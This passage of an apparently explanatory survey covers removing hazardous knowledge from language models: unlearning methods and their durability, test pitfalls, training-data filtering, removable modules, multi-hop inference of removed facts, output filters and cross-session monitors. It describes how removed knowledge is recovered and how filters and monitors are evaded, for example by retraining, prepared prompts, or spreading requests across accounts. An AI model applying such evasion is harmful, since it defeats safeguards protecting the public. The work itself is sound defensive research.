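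Someone who can only send questions to a company's model can't retrain it. *The WMDP Benchmark* therefore excluded further training from the threats it considered, since a company can apply unlearning just before deploying a model. Further training is a greater danger when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then do it and the developer can't withdraw the weights.

Recovery still matters when users can only question a model, because knowledge that returns too easily was probably still in the weights. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared 12 methods and found that those that better resisted further training on the hazardous subject also tended to better resist hostile prompts. Resistance to training on unrelated tasks was less closely linked to resistance to hostile prompts. Retraining tests can therefore give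 some warning of what a determined questioner might get from a model.

### Making removal last

Two papers from 2026 explain in much the same way why removal doesn't last. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose the forget set describes salaries at one company. The directions with the most variation would probably reflect broad features, such as whether a token is a common word or relates to money, while one person's pay would account for little of the variation. If unlearning mostly disturbs the high-variation directions, it damages the model's handling of other text about money. Almost any later training on similar text will then repair the damage and restore the salaries too.

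In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. In the part they examined most closely, the 50 strongest directions for the biosecurity forget set also accounted for 36.4% of the variation in activations on harmless text. Many of these directions corresponded to everyday English words or broad subject terms.

Xiao and colleagues derived a formula for the share of a change that further training reverses:

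share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−aσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the amount of further training and a is a constant. When further training has reversed 95% of the change along a strong direction, it has reversed only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation treats the model as approximately linear, which real models are not, but the measurements showed the same tendency, with changes along the strongest directions often more than 90% reversed.

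RepSelect therefore edits mostly the weaker directions. It first trains a temporary add-on to bring out the unwanted behaviour, then calculates how the weights would have to change to suppress it. It finds the 512 strongest directions in that change and shrinks each in proportion to its strength, so a direction 100 times as strong as the weakest of the 512 keeps 1% of its size. It leaves the other directions unchanged. RepSelect then applies the filtered change once and discards the add-on.

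Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five earlier methods, including RMU, on three models and five datasets. Three datasets covered knowledge (biosecurity, cybersecurity and facts about real people), and two covered tendencies (abusive answers and flattery). They stopped each method before it changed the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text by more than a fixed amount. They then trained each model further on related material and measured how likely it was to give the unwanted answers. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, the reduction in this likelihood that remained with RepSelect was 4 to 40 times that with the best earlier method, with a median of 10. MMLU scores stayed within 1–2% of the original.

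The ratios are so large partly because the earlier methods achieved so little under these rules. On Llama, RMU removed hardly any biosecurity knowledge before reaching the limit on side effects. The result therefore shows that RepSelect is more selective as well as more durable. The remaining drop could also be modest in absolute terms. For abusive answers, each token's probability ended up only 13% below its original level. Sondej and colleagues point out that such reductions multiply, so a particular 50-token answer would keep only about 0.1% of its original probability. But a model can express the same idea in many ways, and that figure covers only one wording.

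Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), changes the loss instead. It removes the average activation and the strongest directions before calculating the loss, so that the loss acts mainly on what is left. MCU can be added to RMU or to MLP Breaking, which makes certain outputs inside the network as unlike the originals as possible. It can also be combined with CIR, an earlier technique that filters the strongest directions out of each weight change. The table gives results for biosecurity on Llama 3.1 8B.

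| Method | WMDP after removal | WMDP after further training | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2% | 39.5% | 63.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

MCU makes little difference when added to RMU alone. With MLP Breaking, CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and MCU lowers the score after further training by another 3.3 points, to near the 25% expected from guessing. RMU also lowered the MMLU score by almost 20 points here, compared with one or two in 2024. The model and the retain set were different, so side effects measured in one experiment are a poor guide to those in another.

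### Why many tests are inconclusive

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests can be wrong in both directions. A model that scores low may still have the knowledge, and one that scores higher after further training may not have had it before that training.

A test for removed knowledge may itself teach the model to answer the questions. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice questions about invented authors, then tested it on questions about other invented authors. Nothing it had learned about the first group should have helped with the second, and the model was older than the dataset, so it couldn't have already known the answers. Its accuracy still rose significantly. The questions evidently contained patterns that gave away answers, and in an unlearning test the same rise would have looked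 like recovered knowledge.

Specially prepared prompts can cause the same problem. In one earlier test, a 100-token prompt raised an altered model's score to nearly 55% on roughly 1,300 four-option biosecurity questions. Feng and colleagues estimate that specifying that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits of information, and 100 tokens can carry about 1,500, so the prompt could in principle have supplied the answers. It seems unlikely that it held them all, since its makers had used fewer than ten questions to prepare it. But in a separate demonstration, a prepared prompt raised the score of a model that had never undergone unlearning from 39.9% to 53.8%, so such a rise isn't enough to show that unlearning failed.

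Scores also depend on the form of the question. With one prepared prompt, a model scored 53.9% when it had to choose a letter but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers report results for several formats and state how much information the test itself could have added.

Fan and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores often make unlearning look more successful than it is. They asked models open questions and measured how often the reply contained the correct answer. The score fell from 0.70 for the original model to 0.16 after RMU, although the RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy was close to guessing. Another method, negative preference optimization (NPO), lowered the score to 0.02, but partly by damaging the model's ability to write. One of the NPO model's replies was a meaningless string repeated over and over. Overall, RMU had the best balance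 between removing knowledge and preserving ability. The open-question results are more relevant to a chatbot, because its users rarely ask multiple-choice questions.

RepSelect and MCU avoid the most obvious form of reteaching by further training the models on one set of items and testing them on another. The example of the invented authors shows that separating the items isn't always enough. A better control would give the same further training to a model that had never learned the subject. If the altered model improved much faster than that model, it must have kept something useful.

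### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns the subject, as Marshall and colleagues recommend for BioTIER's top tier. The simplest approach is to delete whole documents, but documents mostly about other subjects can contain hazardous material. An article on indoor farming, for example, may include a sentence on food-borne disease. Deleting the article also removes what it says about farming, but keeping it lets the model learn from that sentence.

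A model can learn from short passages scattered across many documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from scraps of French in English documents. They therefore tested filters that work on individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, while keeping related knowledge of biology. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens in a large collection of educational web pages, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (individual weights).

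They tried two ways of handling the marked tokens. With masking, the model still reads a medical token as context for later words but isn't trained to predict it. With removal, a placeholder replaces the token, so the model never sees it.

Both kinds of token filtering worked better than document filtering, and the advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered data needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the model trained with token removal. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing would. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology but did not noticeably affect scores in other subjects.

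Rathi and Radford then compared filtering with RMU by training the models further on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the RMU model needed 13 times less text than the model trained with token removal, 3 times less than the one trained with masking, and only 1.5 times less than the one trained with document filtering. This comparison is close to the control described above, and it suggests that RMU had left a good deal of medical knowledge in place. As models of every kind got larger, they needed less further training relative to their original training, and this amount fell fastest for RMU. The 7,000-fold figure compares training from scratch, not further training, so it doesn't mean that the knowledge is 7,000 times harder to restore.

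After the same training in refusal, the model trained with token removal declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, despite lacking medical knowledge. It didn't decline noticeably more questions on other subjects. Rathi and Radford think it had learned to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. It was worse at distinguishing one medical specialty from another, so this might not help a developer who wants different rules for different hazards.

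These were small models, and medicine is a much broader subject than most hazards. Rathi and Radford caution that a far more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from text that a search tool finds. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites another study that also found filtering more effective at larger sizes, but its language models had at most 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use.

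Developers can also combine filtering with active suppression. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models on filtered data and periodically adjusted their weights during training to make medical text harder to predict. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. The suppression also somewhat weakened the knowledge that the model should keep, although the trade-off improved as models grew.

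Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers already include a basic form of data filtering in their safety work. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was trained without certain viral genomes. The effect is hard to judge because, according to the study of protein models, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed if it had been trained on them.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

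Filtering the training data gives every user the same restricted model, so a developer who also wanted to serve approved virologists would have to train a second one. Some researchers instead let the model learn the hazardous material but try to keep it in a part of the network that the developer can remove.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removes knowledge from a model's weights by reserving some of the parameters for a chosen subject. During training, the method limits which parameters can learn from text on that subject, and the developer deletes the reserved ones at the end. The experimenters tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with a weak filter, which deleted only biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. Their method balanced losing biology and keeping everything else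 better than either filter did.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, gives each category of hazardous knowledge a separate module, which the developer can switch on or off. One model could serve the public with every module off and a vetted laboratory with one on. In experiments, a single model approximated several models, each trained without a different category of data. AE Studio, which developed GRAM with Anthropic, reports that removal held up under further training, while knowledge removed by a leading unlearning method came back almost completely.

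Switching a module off removes the knowledge from the public copy of the model, but the developer still has the module and has to keep it secure. GRAM is also experimental. Anthropic has not applied it to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) questions whether to remove hazardous knowledge that is also valuable to science, because unlearning can damage related knowledge. Its method keeps the knowledge in the model but hides it, by putting a marker before hazardous sentences during training and teaching the model to refuse hazardous questions while still answering harmless ones.

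### Knowing which texts are hazardous

All these methods depend on someone identifying the hazardous material, but they need different amounts of detail at different times.

| Method | What the developer has to identify | When |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | A sample of texts on the hazardous subject | After training |
| RepSelect | Examples of the unwanted facts or behaviour, and closely matched harmless text | After training |
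| Document filtering | Every document with hazardous content | Before training |
| Token filtering | Every hazardous passage within the documents | Before training |
| DETER | The material to filter out, and text to suppress | Before and during training |
| GRAM | Hazardous text, sorted by category | Before training |

Unlearning needs only examples, and a developer can apply it when a new hazard is discovered. The developer has less control over how far the effect spreads, as RMU's losses in virology showed. Filtering the training data requires a decision about the entire collection, and if the developer overlooks a hazard, the model learns it before anyone notices. Gathering examples for unlearning is also risky, because a well-chosen forget set would help someone with bad intentions. Sondej and colleagues therefore used only public datasets rather than collecting new harmful text.

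Nobody can check a whole training collection by hand, so developers filter it with classifiers. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time. When they deliberately added even a few more errors, filtering became much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this also removes more harmless text. The reference labels came from models much more capable than the ones being trained, and the developer of a leading model may have no such model to label its data.

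Removable modules may cope better than pretraining filtering with hazardous texts that labelling missed, which *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* gives as one of its main reasons for preferring them. Filtering leaves an unlabelled text in the training data, where the whole model can learn from it. With a module, the model may already be using the reserved parameters for that subject, so some of what it learns from the unlabelled text may end up there too.

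Even with perfect labels of this kind, we wouldn't know exactly which texts to remove. Rathi and Radford's classifier identifies text about medicine, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. A passage on statistics or chemistry might improve a model's medical answers without mentioning a disease, and the classifier isn't meant to mark such passages.

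## Removed facts that can still be worked out, and how removal compares with filtering

Removing a fact perfectly from a model is not always enough to hide it, because the fact may follow from others the model retains. Suppose a developer removes the fact that Ruth is Tom's grandmother, but the model retains the facts that Ruth is Sam's mother and that Sam is Tom's father. Anyone who gets those two facts can work out the missing one. Likewise, deleting the new colleague's salary from the payroll system would not hide it if the March and April totals stayed available.

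### Superficial and deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) formalized this problem in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They start with a set K of facts the model knows and a set R of rules for deriving new facts, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent". The deductive closure, written Ω(K, R), contains every fact in K and every fact that follows from K under the rules in any number of steps.

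Let U be all the facts that an unlearning method removes, including any it removes by accident. The method has deeply unlearned a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

which means that k doesn't follow from the facts that are left. If the model loses k but k still follows from the rest, the unlearning is superficial.

To unlearn the grandmother fact deeply, the developer must also remove one of the two parent links. Either link will do, so there are two minimal sets of facts to remove. A set is minimal if putting back any one of its facts would let the grandmother fact be deduced again.

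The number of minimal sets grows with the number of routes to the fact. Suppose the model also knows that Ruth is Lily's grandmother and that Lily is Tom's sister, and another rule is that siblings share grandmothers. The developer must now break both the route through Sam and the route through Lily. There are two ways to break each route, so there are four minimal sets of three facts each.

Wu and colleagues compare what a method removed with whichever minimal set it came closest to completing:

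recall = the largest value of |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*|, over all minimal sets U\*

Suppose a method removes the grandmother fact, the link between Ruth and Sam, and Sam's birthplace. It has removed two of the three facts in a minimal set, so its recall is 67%, and the grandmother fact still follows through Lily. Any recall below 100% means that the target fact still follows, because breaking every route to it requires removing all of some minimal set. A second measure, accuracy, is the share of facts outside the minimal set that the model keeps. If the model knew 15 facts, 12 are outside the set, and losing Sam's birthplace makes the accuracy 11/12, or 92%.

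Deep unlearning would be a strong protection if a developer could achieve it, because the removed fact wouldn't follow from any number of the model's answers, whoever collected them. A query auditor, by contrast, needs a complete record of earlier answers. However, deep unlearning protects only against deductions that use the listed rules, and only against people who bring no relevant facts of their own. Suppose the developer removed the link between Ruth and Sam. A neighbour who already knows that Ruth is Sam's mother can ask who Tom's father is, learn that it is Sam, and infer that Ruth is Tom's grandmother. Removing the link between Sam and Tom instead would have prevented this.

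### The cost of removing one family fact

To test unlearning methods, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. They used invented people because real databases have too many gaps. For example, a database might list country A as a neighbour of country B but not B as a neighbour of A. They trained four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on these facts, then used four methods to try to unlearn 55 of the family relationships, one at a time.

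Superficial unlearning was easy. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the target text less likely, removed a single fact without much damage to the others. Deep unlearning could require removing more than ten facts, and no method achieved both 80% recall and 80% accuracy on any of the models. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which averaged 77% accuracy when recall was at least 80%, so the model lost almost a quarter of the other facts when one was unlearned. Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. On the two larger models, accuracy stayed above 80% for biographical facts but was only about 60% for family relationships.

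The models and methods dated from 2024, and the larger models did better than the smaller ones. But the 80% threshold was lenient, since a fact with 80% recall can still be worked out. The scores may also be slightly too low, because finding the best-matching minimal set can be computationally very hard and the program checked only a random selection.

### Questions that depend on a removed fact

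Other tests check whether a model can still use a removed fact as a step towards another answer. Suppose a developer removes the fact that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, then asks the model on which continent he held citizenship. This is a multi-hop question because the answer combines two facts. A correct answer suggests that the model never fully lost the removed fact, although the model could also have learned the continent separately or guessed it. The answer doesn't show that the removed fact can be worked out from other facts.

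Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, found that unlearning facts affected direct questions much more than multi-hop questions that depended on those facts. They unlearned single facts in Llama 3.1 8B with negative preference optimization, plus further training on the facts to be kept. The share of removed facts that they could extract with direct questions fell from 99.2% to 66.8%. For multi-hop questions, the share fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%.

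The proposed remedy, MUNCH, splits a question into steps and has the original model draft an answer to each. If the unlearned model is very uncertain about any of those answers, the system replies that it doesn't know. MUNCH is an output filter because the original model stays in use with all its knowledge.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote multi-hop questions in six logical forms, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. Unlearning's success depended heavily on the form of the question. With one method on Llama 3.1 8B, the fall in accuracy ranged from 28% to 69% across the forms, so a test with only one form could be badly misleading.

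They then used three published techniques to recover answers the models had stopped giving. In 40 of the 54 combinations of model, unlearning method and recovery technique, they recovered a larger share of the multi-hop answers than of the direct ones. For RMU on Llama, one technique recovered 59.2% of direct answers and 76.3% of multi-hop answers. For one of the six unlearning methods, though, direct answers were more often the easier ones to recover.

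Guessing may explain part of the difference. There are only a few continents but about 200 countries, so a model that has lost a person's nationality could still name the right continent fairly often. Asking the same questions of a model that never learned the facts would show how much guessing contributes.

### Cutting the supporting facts

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) present DUMIC, a method that removes a target fact along with other facts that could be used to infer it. For example, if only the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings were removed, the model could still infer it from knowing that Arthur is the father of both.

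DUMIC first searches the model's knowledge for chains of facts that connect the two people, using names from the model's answers and others it detects in the model's intermediate layers. Another language model then checks whether each chain implies the target. Finally, DUMIC selects a set of facts to remove that breaks every chain it found, choosing the set with the lowest total model confidence. It therefore tends to spare the facts in which the model has the most confidence.

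Wang and colleagues tested two models on the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most supporting chains. The table shows their results with gradient ascent. The chain score measures how far the model's confidence has fallen in the weakest fact of each chain. A chain scores 100% if the model now gets any of its facts wrong.

| Model | What they removed | Chain score | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
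|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Nothing | 0% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 79.9% | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 96.3% | 70.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and DUMIC's selection | 92.6% | 74.5% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Nothing | 0% | 100% | 81.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 55.2% | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
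| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and DUMIC's selection | 69.0% | 90.5% | 69.8% |

On Gemma, removing all the supporting facts made the model unusable, while DUMIC's selection left it usable but broke fewer chains. On Qwen, DUMIC broke more chains than removing the targets alone, but it also changed a quarter of the answers about nearby facts. DUMIC barely changed general knowledge scores on either model.

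The chain score is an average, but a questioner needs only one intact chain. The reference data for Qwen contained about 32 chains per target. If every chain were either fully broken or fully intact, a score of 92.6% would leave two or three intact chains for a typical target. The score on Qwen also fell as the number of targets grew, from 99% with 50 targets to 73% with 200, averaged over five unlearning methods. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed more of the chains behind the additional targets.

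Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, take the opposite approach to nearby facts. Their method, NEDS, suppresses the target while training the model to keep up to ten related facts. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 100% for forgetting on both direct and multi-hop questions about Wikidata facts, while its score on unrelated facts fell only from 72.8% to 69.8%. Negative preference optimization scored 63.5% for forgetting on the direct questions and 40.6% on the multi-hop ones. NEDS scored lower, at 72.5%, on reversed questions, such as asking which country a city is the capital of after the model has stopped naming that country's capital.

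The multi-hop scores for NEDS measure what the model fails to answer, but a person can still combine the related facts that NEDS protects. If those facts imply the removed fact, the unlearning is superficial by Wu and colleagues' definition, even with a perfect score.

### From family trees to scientific knowledge

All these tests use biographical, fictional or encyclopedic facts, which can be written as a subject, a relation and an object. Rules about family relationships are also exact, so a program can calculate what follows from them. Nobody has a complete list of facts and rules for biology. An expert may also draw a conclusion from a set of scientific facts that a student would miss, and some conclusions need an experiment to confirm them.

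Scientific knowledge might therefore be harder to remove than a family fact, because a general principle supports many conclusions and a developer can't remove it without damaging the model's knowledge of the whole subject. Or removal might be more effective than these tests suggest, because someone who has all the facts may still lack the skill to connect them. Dahal and colleagues provide a little evidence that general knowledge is harder to unlearn. They found everyday associations, such as what an object is used for, much harder to remove than Wikidata facts, but they didn't test multi-hop questions on those associations.

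Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, test dual-use knowledge more directly. They paired 2,583 harmful texts with benign texts about the same 68 concepts, trained models on both, and tried to make the models unlearn only the harmful ones. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, gradient ascent reduced similarity to the harmful reference answers from 0.68 to 0.12, but also reduced similarity to the benign ones from 0.70 to 0.09. None of the four methods came close to matching a model trained only on the benign texts. This suggests that current methods have trouble separating two uses of the same knowledge, which a developer would have to do to preserve legitimate biology knowledge.

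### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A user can also give a model information that it lacks. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this can undo even perfect unlearning. In their example, a developer removes the concept of a tiger but keeps "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt as a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will still need filters. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in a paper later published as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025), agree that unlearning is "not a general-purpose solution" for controlling what models do.

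The argument is sound for a model that reasons well, but Shumailov and colleagues offer no experiments. Its importance also depends on how much the user supplies. A user who pastes in a complete answer gains nothing when the model repeats it. The danger arises when a user supplies a small part and the model works out the rest from the knowledge it kept.

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, found that many current unlearning methods also damage a model's ability to use a removed fact when the prompt contains it. They made two small models unlearn facts about invented authors, then asked about those facts with the answer in the prompt. All six methods lowered Gemma 2B's score, by 15.5% to 100%. After RMU, the score was below 0.05 out of 1, and one reply was a string of repeated syllables.

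Peng and colleagues wanted to fix this because a user may legitimately ask a model to work with a document whose contents it has unlearned. They added a training term that keeps the model's replies close to the original model's whenever the prompt supplies the fact. With this term, RMU's score rose to 0.99, and the methods they tested still removed direct recall almost as well as before.

The damage that Peng and colleagues repaired may have accidentally provided some protection against hazardous knowledge in a prompt. As unlearning becomes more precise, models should get better at using what users supply, which would make Shumailov and colleagues' concern more serious. But Peng and colleagues tested whether models could use a stated answer, which is easier than reasoning from a new definition.

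### How simple filters compare with unlearning

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, tested short instructions and simple filters on three unlearning benchmarks to see whether unlearning works better than these safeguards, which take much less compute.

The TOFU benchmark contains 4,000 questions about invented authors. When GPT-4 checked each answer before release, it withheld 92% to 98% of the answers about authors the model was supposed to forget, and the system answered more than 99% of the other questions correctly. A search for the authors' names did about as well, because nearly every question names an author. This is a weakness of the benchmark, since a name search could easily miss a question that only describes the author.

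On WMDP, Thaker and colleagues used a small model to judge whether a question would suit a general college exam. If not, they told the main model to answer incorrectly. The table compares this filter with the published results for RMU.

| Test | Original model | RMU | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7% | 31.2% | 47.5% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 37.4% |
| WMDP chemical security | 45.8% | 45.8% | 35.3% |
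| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 48.2% |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% | 64.0% |
| MMLU overall | 58.1% | 57.1% | 56.6% |

RMU suppressed far more biosecurity knowledge, but the filter did far less damage to ordinary knowledge of virology and computer security. The filter also did better on chemical security, but that comparison isn't fair because RMU's developers hadn't tried to remove chemical knowledge. A stronger filter might suppress biosecurity knowledge as well as RMU does. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) reports an experiment in which a system of several GPT-4 sessions scored 26.3% on the biosecurity questions, compared with 28.3% for RMU. Both scores are so close to the 25% expected from guessing that the difference means little.

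Thaker and colleagues assumed that users ask ordinary questions through an interface, don't try to evade the safeguards, and don't choose questions based on earlier answers. Their results therefore show that the benchmarks poorly distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge, but not that a simple filter would protect as well as removal against an adaptive questioner.

### The same questioner against a filter and against removal

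The table compares the two safeguards in four situations. In all four, the filter checks each conversation separately, and unlearning has removed the target facts but not everything that implies them.

| Situation | Output filter | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Many questions through an interface | Every request is another chance for the filter to miss something | Repetition can't bring back a missing fact, but kept facts may imply it |
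| Answers pooled from several accounts | The filter never checks the pooled answers together | Extra accounts don't bring the fact back, but people can still combine kept facts |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs the model can leave the filter out | The removal stays with the weights, but further training may undo it |
| Knowledge supplied in the prompt | The filter can check the prompt and block the request | The model may be able to reason with what the user supplies |

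Repeated attempts help a questioner much more against a filter than against removal, because a model that has really lost the knowledge can't output it, however many requests get through. If a filter misses one hazardous request in 1,000, and its misses are independent, someone who sends 1,000 such requests has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Spreading the requests over ten accounts doesn't change those odds, but it makes the pattern harder to notice.

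Neither safeguard stops people from combining permitted answers. A filter could reduce the risk by comparing new requests with earlier ones, though only for accounts the provider can link. Deep unlearning could reduce it without a record of earlier requests, but the tests on family facts show that it can also remove a lot of related knowledge.

### Mistakes, experts and lost knowledge

A filter is easier to correct than a removal. When Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology classifier in August 2026, users regained many harmless answers without any change to the model's knowledge. A developer who removes too much has to return to an earlier copy of the model or train it on the lost material again. But because a filter is so easy to change, one mistake can expose everything it hides.

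A filter also makes it simpler to serve vetted experts, as Fable and Mythos show, whereas removal requires a second model or removable modules.

Filtering and removal both make a model less useful to honest users, but the losses from filtering are easier to see. Fable notifies users when it switches to a weaker model, so they know to look elsewhere or try again. A student who asks an unlearned model about ordinary virology may get a wrong answer with no warning. Thaker and colleagues found that unlearned models were more likely to invent answers than models with prompt-based safeguards, which more reliably declined.

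### The case for using both

Removal and filtering fail in different situations, so each can cover some of the other's weaknesses. Removal limits what a user gets when the filter misses a request. A filter can catch hazardous material in a prompt, which removal can't do, and it can guard against a newly recognised hazard while the developer prepares a new version of the model. Thaker and colleagues suggest a similar stopgap, using prompts to hide knowledge until the developer can remove it.

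A developer could also remove some material and filter the rest. Removal makes most sense for narrow, very dangerous knowledge that few people need, such as the topics in BioTIER's top tier. A filter is better suited to dual-use research, because approved scientists need access and the boundary is likely to move. For models with downloadable weights, the developer has to rely mostly on removal, since it can't make anyone run the filter.

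Combining removal with filtering still leaves some gaps. If nobody recognises that a piece of knowledge is hazardous, the developer will neither remove it nor filter it. And if a removed fact follows from ordinary biology that the model should keep teaching, the developer can't remove the supporting facts without harming students and researchers. A questioner could then work out the removed fact through a series of questions. Each answer may be harmless on its own, so a safeguard could detect the attempt only by considering the requests together.

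## Monitors that connect requests across sessions

A stateful monitor evaluates each request together with earlier ones it has stored. In the payroll example, a request for April's total is routine on its own, but if the same user asked for March's total last week and has just asked who joined on April 1, the combined answers could reveal the new employee's pay. To detect this, the monitor has to store information from each request, find what is relevant to the new one, and evaluate it all together before the system answers.

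Leading developers already do some of this. Anthropic monitors across accounts. According to its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI has automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Researchers have also published their own designs and tested them, mostly on cyberattacks rather than biology.

### Choosing questions that can test a monitor

Brown and colleagues built a test set called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They put several thousand multiple-choice questions through three filters, and about 1% passed all three. Their 2025 experiments also measured how much harmless answers help a weak model.

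| What a question had to satisfy | How they checked | Biology questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Strong unguarded models can answer it | Several strong models that were willing to answer all chose the same option | 4,042 |
| Guarded models refuse it | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet declined | 1,227 |
| Weak models miss it | Two weaker models got it wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

Easier questions would give misleading results. If a weak model without safeguards can already answer a question, cutting off a strong model's help prevents nothing, but the monitor would still appear to provide protection. If models with safeguards answer the question openly, the monitor has no restriction to enforce. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, for example, answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions without refusing. Questions that no model can answer would also mislead, because every monitor would look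 successful.

The new questions also measure ability better. Across ten models, scores on them closely followed general ability in biology, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. But agreement between models doesn't prove an answer correct, since they may all make the same mistake. The set will also quickly become less useful, since two stronger open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B, already answered 68% and 73% of its biology questions correctly without help.

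### A buffer of one user's riskiest requests

Brown and colleagues' own monitor starts with a classifier that gives every request a harm score. For each user, the monitor keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests from all sessions. When a new request arrives, a language model reads all the saved requests, ordered from most to least harmful, and labels the user harmful or benign. If the user is labeled harmful, the system denies their later requests.

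The buffer is limited because the judging model can process only so much text at once. Keeping only the 30 most recent requests would be simpler, but the monitor would discard anything older, however alarming.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. They counted requests related to the refused questions as harmful and requests related to WMDP questions as harmless, so both kinds were about sensitive subjects. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for whole buffers. A smaller model trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79.

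The researchers also set the monitor to catch 90% of harmful cases and checked how many of its flags were right. When one in 100 of a harmful user's requests was harmful, 13.0% of the buffer monitor's flags were right, compared with 1.5% when a classifier scored each request alone. At one in 1,000, the figures were 13.9% and 0.3%. The buffer monitor's flags were therefore right much more often than the classifier's when harmful requests were rare, but more than four in five were still wrong. The paper calls the share of flags that were wrong a "false positive rate", which normally means the share of innocent users that a monitor flags.

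The design needs fairly little storage and computation, because it keeps a short list for each user and adds one call to a language model. Its main weakness is that the first score decides what enters the buffer. A request for March's payroll total looks no worse than any other request for a total, so it might never be added. Brown and colleagues also found that a determined user could still cause considerably more false alarms. The monitor works only if the provider can link a user's sessions, which Brown and colleagues assume is possible through a stable account.

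Storing a user's whole history doesn't necessarily work better. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared judges that read the complete history, only the 50 most telling messages, or each session separately. On the harder of two test sets, many attacks weren't visible in any single session.

| What the judge read | Attacks caught, of 26 | False alarms on ordinary traffic, of 14 | False alarms on confusing but benign traffic, of 14 |
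|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The complete history | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| The 50 most telling messages | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The judge missed half of the attacks even though the complete histories fitted easily within its reading limit. Azarafrooz, of Intrinsec AI, attributes this to the volume of harmless material around the evidence. The exact numbers mean little with so few scenarios and a single family of judging models, but the false alarms on confusing traffic show that a monitor can look faultless on ordinary requests and still flag many people whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

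### Grouping similar requests across accounts

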